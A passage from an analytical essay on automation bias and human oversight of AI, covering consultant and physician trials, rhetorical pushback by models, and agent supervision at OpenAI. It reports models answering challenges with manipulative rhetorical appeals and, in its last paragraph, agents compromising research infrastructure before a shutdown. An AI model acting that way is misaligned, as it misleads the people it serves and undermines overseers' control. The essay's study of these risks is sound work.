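A 2023 experiment with management consultants comes closer to the 1987 comparison because the model's advice could be wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and had others work without it. On one task that was beyond what the model could do well, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel", although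 they wrote up their answers better than those without AI. He adds that many consultants with AI got this task right.

Several of the same researchers later examined how consultants worked with the model on a single strategic task. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the three groups they found, which they called Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators. Cyborgs, about 60 per cent of the sample, went back and forth with the model at every stage of the task (On EdTech, 2026). Centaurs, about 14 per cent, used it only for selected parts of the work. Self-Automators, the remaining quarter or so, handed most of the work over to it.

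According to the researchers' account in Fortune (2026), consultants who kept control of the analysis and judged the model's contributions for themselves were not misled by its confident mistakes. Cyborgs were heavily engaged but sometimes accepted wrong answers. Some asked the model to check its own work, and its justification convinced them.

A Cyborg who asks the model to verify an answer is active in one sense, but the check comes from the same source as the answer. The active technician in the mailroom used a fact the program didn't have, that the lamp was lit. So Cyborgs and Centaurs may differ less in how much they engaged than in whether they had their own grounds for judging the answer.

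The consultants all had the same tool and the same task, which makes the groups easier to compare. But they chose how to work, and the stronger analysts may have been the ones who kept control. On EdTech also cautions that the categories are not rigid and that the sample was narrow.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers have run trials in which they control when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

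Physicians whose recommendations had no errors scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations were flawed. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

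Someone who copied all six recommendations would have got only half the diagnoses right, if each planted error changed the leading diagnosis. The physicians did much better, so they must have caught some errors or reached some diagnoses on their own. The trial shows that wrong advice lowered performance even among people with training, but it did not assign anyone to passive or active use. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice.

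#### When checking the sources made things worse

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded how physicians changed their minds on each question. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system in which a language model retrieves medical documents and cites them. Before giving a final answer, they had to judge whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, so everyone did at least some checking.

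The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one citation supported CORA:

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
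| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Citations that seemed supportive were associated with better decisions when CORA was right and worse ones when it was wrong. The physicians were checking CORA's answer against evidence that CORA had selected. By contrast, when DELTA asks a technician to attach a test gauge, the second reading comes from a separate instrument.

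The researchers did not control which citations seemed supportive. Questions with misleading citations may also have been harder, which would have made physicians less sure of their own answers. The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise, although the gap between them is wide.

CORA seems to have been more accurate than the physicians who used it. The paper's percentages imply that it correctly answered about 88 per cent of a subset of 192 questions that three physicians each rated. The physicians' final accuracy was 82.6 per cent across all their decisions. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions. It suggests that the physicians gained from using CORA but did no better than CORA alone, which is less than Woods and Hollnagel expected of a joint cognitive system.

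Other medical trials suggest the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 took longer on patient-care tasks but scored higher than physicians without it. They did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. This is closer to assigning engagement, because a physician who asks for a second opinion has already formed a view. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Forming a view first may still help, but physicians in this trial could benefit without doing so.

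#### A warning about particular answers

In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three other types of language model. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

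Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, differences in expertise are unlikely to explain the result. The traffic light also showed physicians which answers to doubt. In signal detection terms, it could improve their sensitivity, whereas a general instruction to be careful might only make them more suspicious of every answer. The trial did not test such an instruction, and it combined the traffic light with the information about ChatGPT's accuracy, so their separate effects are unknown. The light would also be of little help when all the models made the same mistake.

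### What a technician can ask a language model

Evidence about equipment technicians is much thinner. *Empowering Medical Equipment Sustainability in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) describes an assistant for people who repair medical equipment. It retrieves passages from technical documents, looks up error codes and uses GPT-3.5 to write its replies. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated a similar assistant's replies to six prompts. Such ratings can show whether the replies seem useful, but not what a technician does after a wrong reply.

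A doctoral student in psychology interviewed in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) almost had to cancel a day of experiments because of a problem with a computer's graphics card. She asked ChatGPT for all the possible causes and any workarounds, and asked whether she could replace the cable. She was using it as an instrument, asking the kind of question that a technician in a locomotive shop could not ask DELTA. She was not an expert in hardware, and said that she did not have to "know every single thing". This is a single account, from someone who evidently found the advice useful.

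In the mailroom, a technician with a language model could type that the lamp was lit until they opened the panel. The rule-based program had no question about the lamp, so it could not use this fact. A language model can use facts that nobody planned for, and might suggest that opening the panel had cut the power. It would also let the technician correct a reading without restarting the session.

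This freedom is of little use to a technician who doesn't think of mentioning the lamp. The fixed program made everyone check the plug and the fuse, whereas someone using a language model has more influence over what the conversation covers. Passive use is also more extreme with a language model. The passive technician still took every measurement, but the programmers who delegated everything only had to describe the task and paste in the result.

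#### An advisor that argues

Questioning a language model can lead it to produce more forceful arguments for its answers, a problem that Roth and colleagues' technicians did not have to deal with. In a study of 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some challenged a model's analyses by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the model then produced more forceful arguments for the same analyses, with appeals to its credibility, to logic and to emotion. It also produced large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*.

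Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further than the evidence when she told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A model can produce strong arguments without changing anyone's mind, and the Centaurs evidently resisted wrong advice. But the finding does show why it is risky to check an answer by asking the model about it. A rule-based program might repeat a wrong request indefinitely, but it would not generate a new argument each time the technician objected.

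In other settings, language models defer to the user. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares models on their own with models that received either an expert clinician's view of the case or a deliberately misleading one. The researchers ran 61 cases 20 times under each condition. As the title indicates, the clinician's input could move a model towards a correct recommendation or a harmful one.

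These results are hard to combine into a single rule about how models respond to disagreement, because the models, tasks and kinds of input differed. Users find it harder to recover from a wrong answer if the model keeps giving it after they object, but they can also spoil a right answer if the model changes it too easily. A technician who insisted that the power supply was dead might get a model of this second kind to agree, and could then mistake its agreement for independent support.

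### Supervising an agent

A conversational model leaves the measuring and repairing to the person. An AI agent carries out a series of actions itself, such as editing files, running tests and using the results to decide what to do next. The person sets the task, watches some of the work and steps in when necessary.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one intervention by the company's own researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the same figure but says that these tasks "required" an intervention, which is a stronger claim. A researcher may step in because the agent is stuck or because they have changed their mind about what they want.

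The figure suggests that people often remain active with agents, but not that their involvement caused the success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers intervened in 55 of 100 successful tasks and 80 of 100 failed ones. This could happen even if every intervention had helped, because people step in more often when an agent is struggling. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also studied its own researchers using its own products, and they know far more about AI than most users do.

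An agent also changes what the person sees. The human in Woods's diagram gathered data for the machine, but an agent gathers much of its own, so it is less likely to depend on a person's misreading of a meter and can easily repeat a test. However, the technician noticed the lit lamp because they were standing in the mailroom. Someone who reads an agent's report at the end of a task has fewer chances to come across a fact the agent missed.

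Supervisors may also have less attention for each task. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using the equivalent of 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work, and more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions. OpenAI did not report how many mistakes its researchers missed, so it is unknown whether they became complacent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce people's mental involvement further than their conversational assistant did, but they did not test an agent.

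OpenAI says its agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that had held sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Based partly on colleagues' impressions, OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the agents have removed an obstacle to research. Researchers may also be talking less with people who could offer a fresh view of a problem, and the experts who ran the sessions may be getting less practice.

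Agents also make it harder to prevent a mistake by doing nothing. DELTA could not replace a part, so a technician who had doubts could prevent a wrong repair by not making it. An agent, however, continues until it finishes or something stops it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions.
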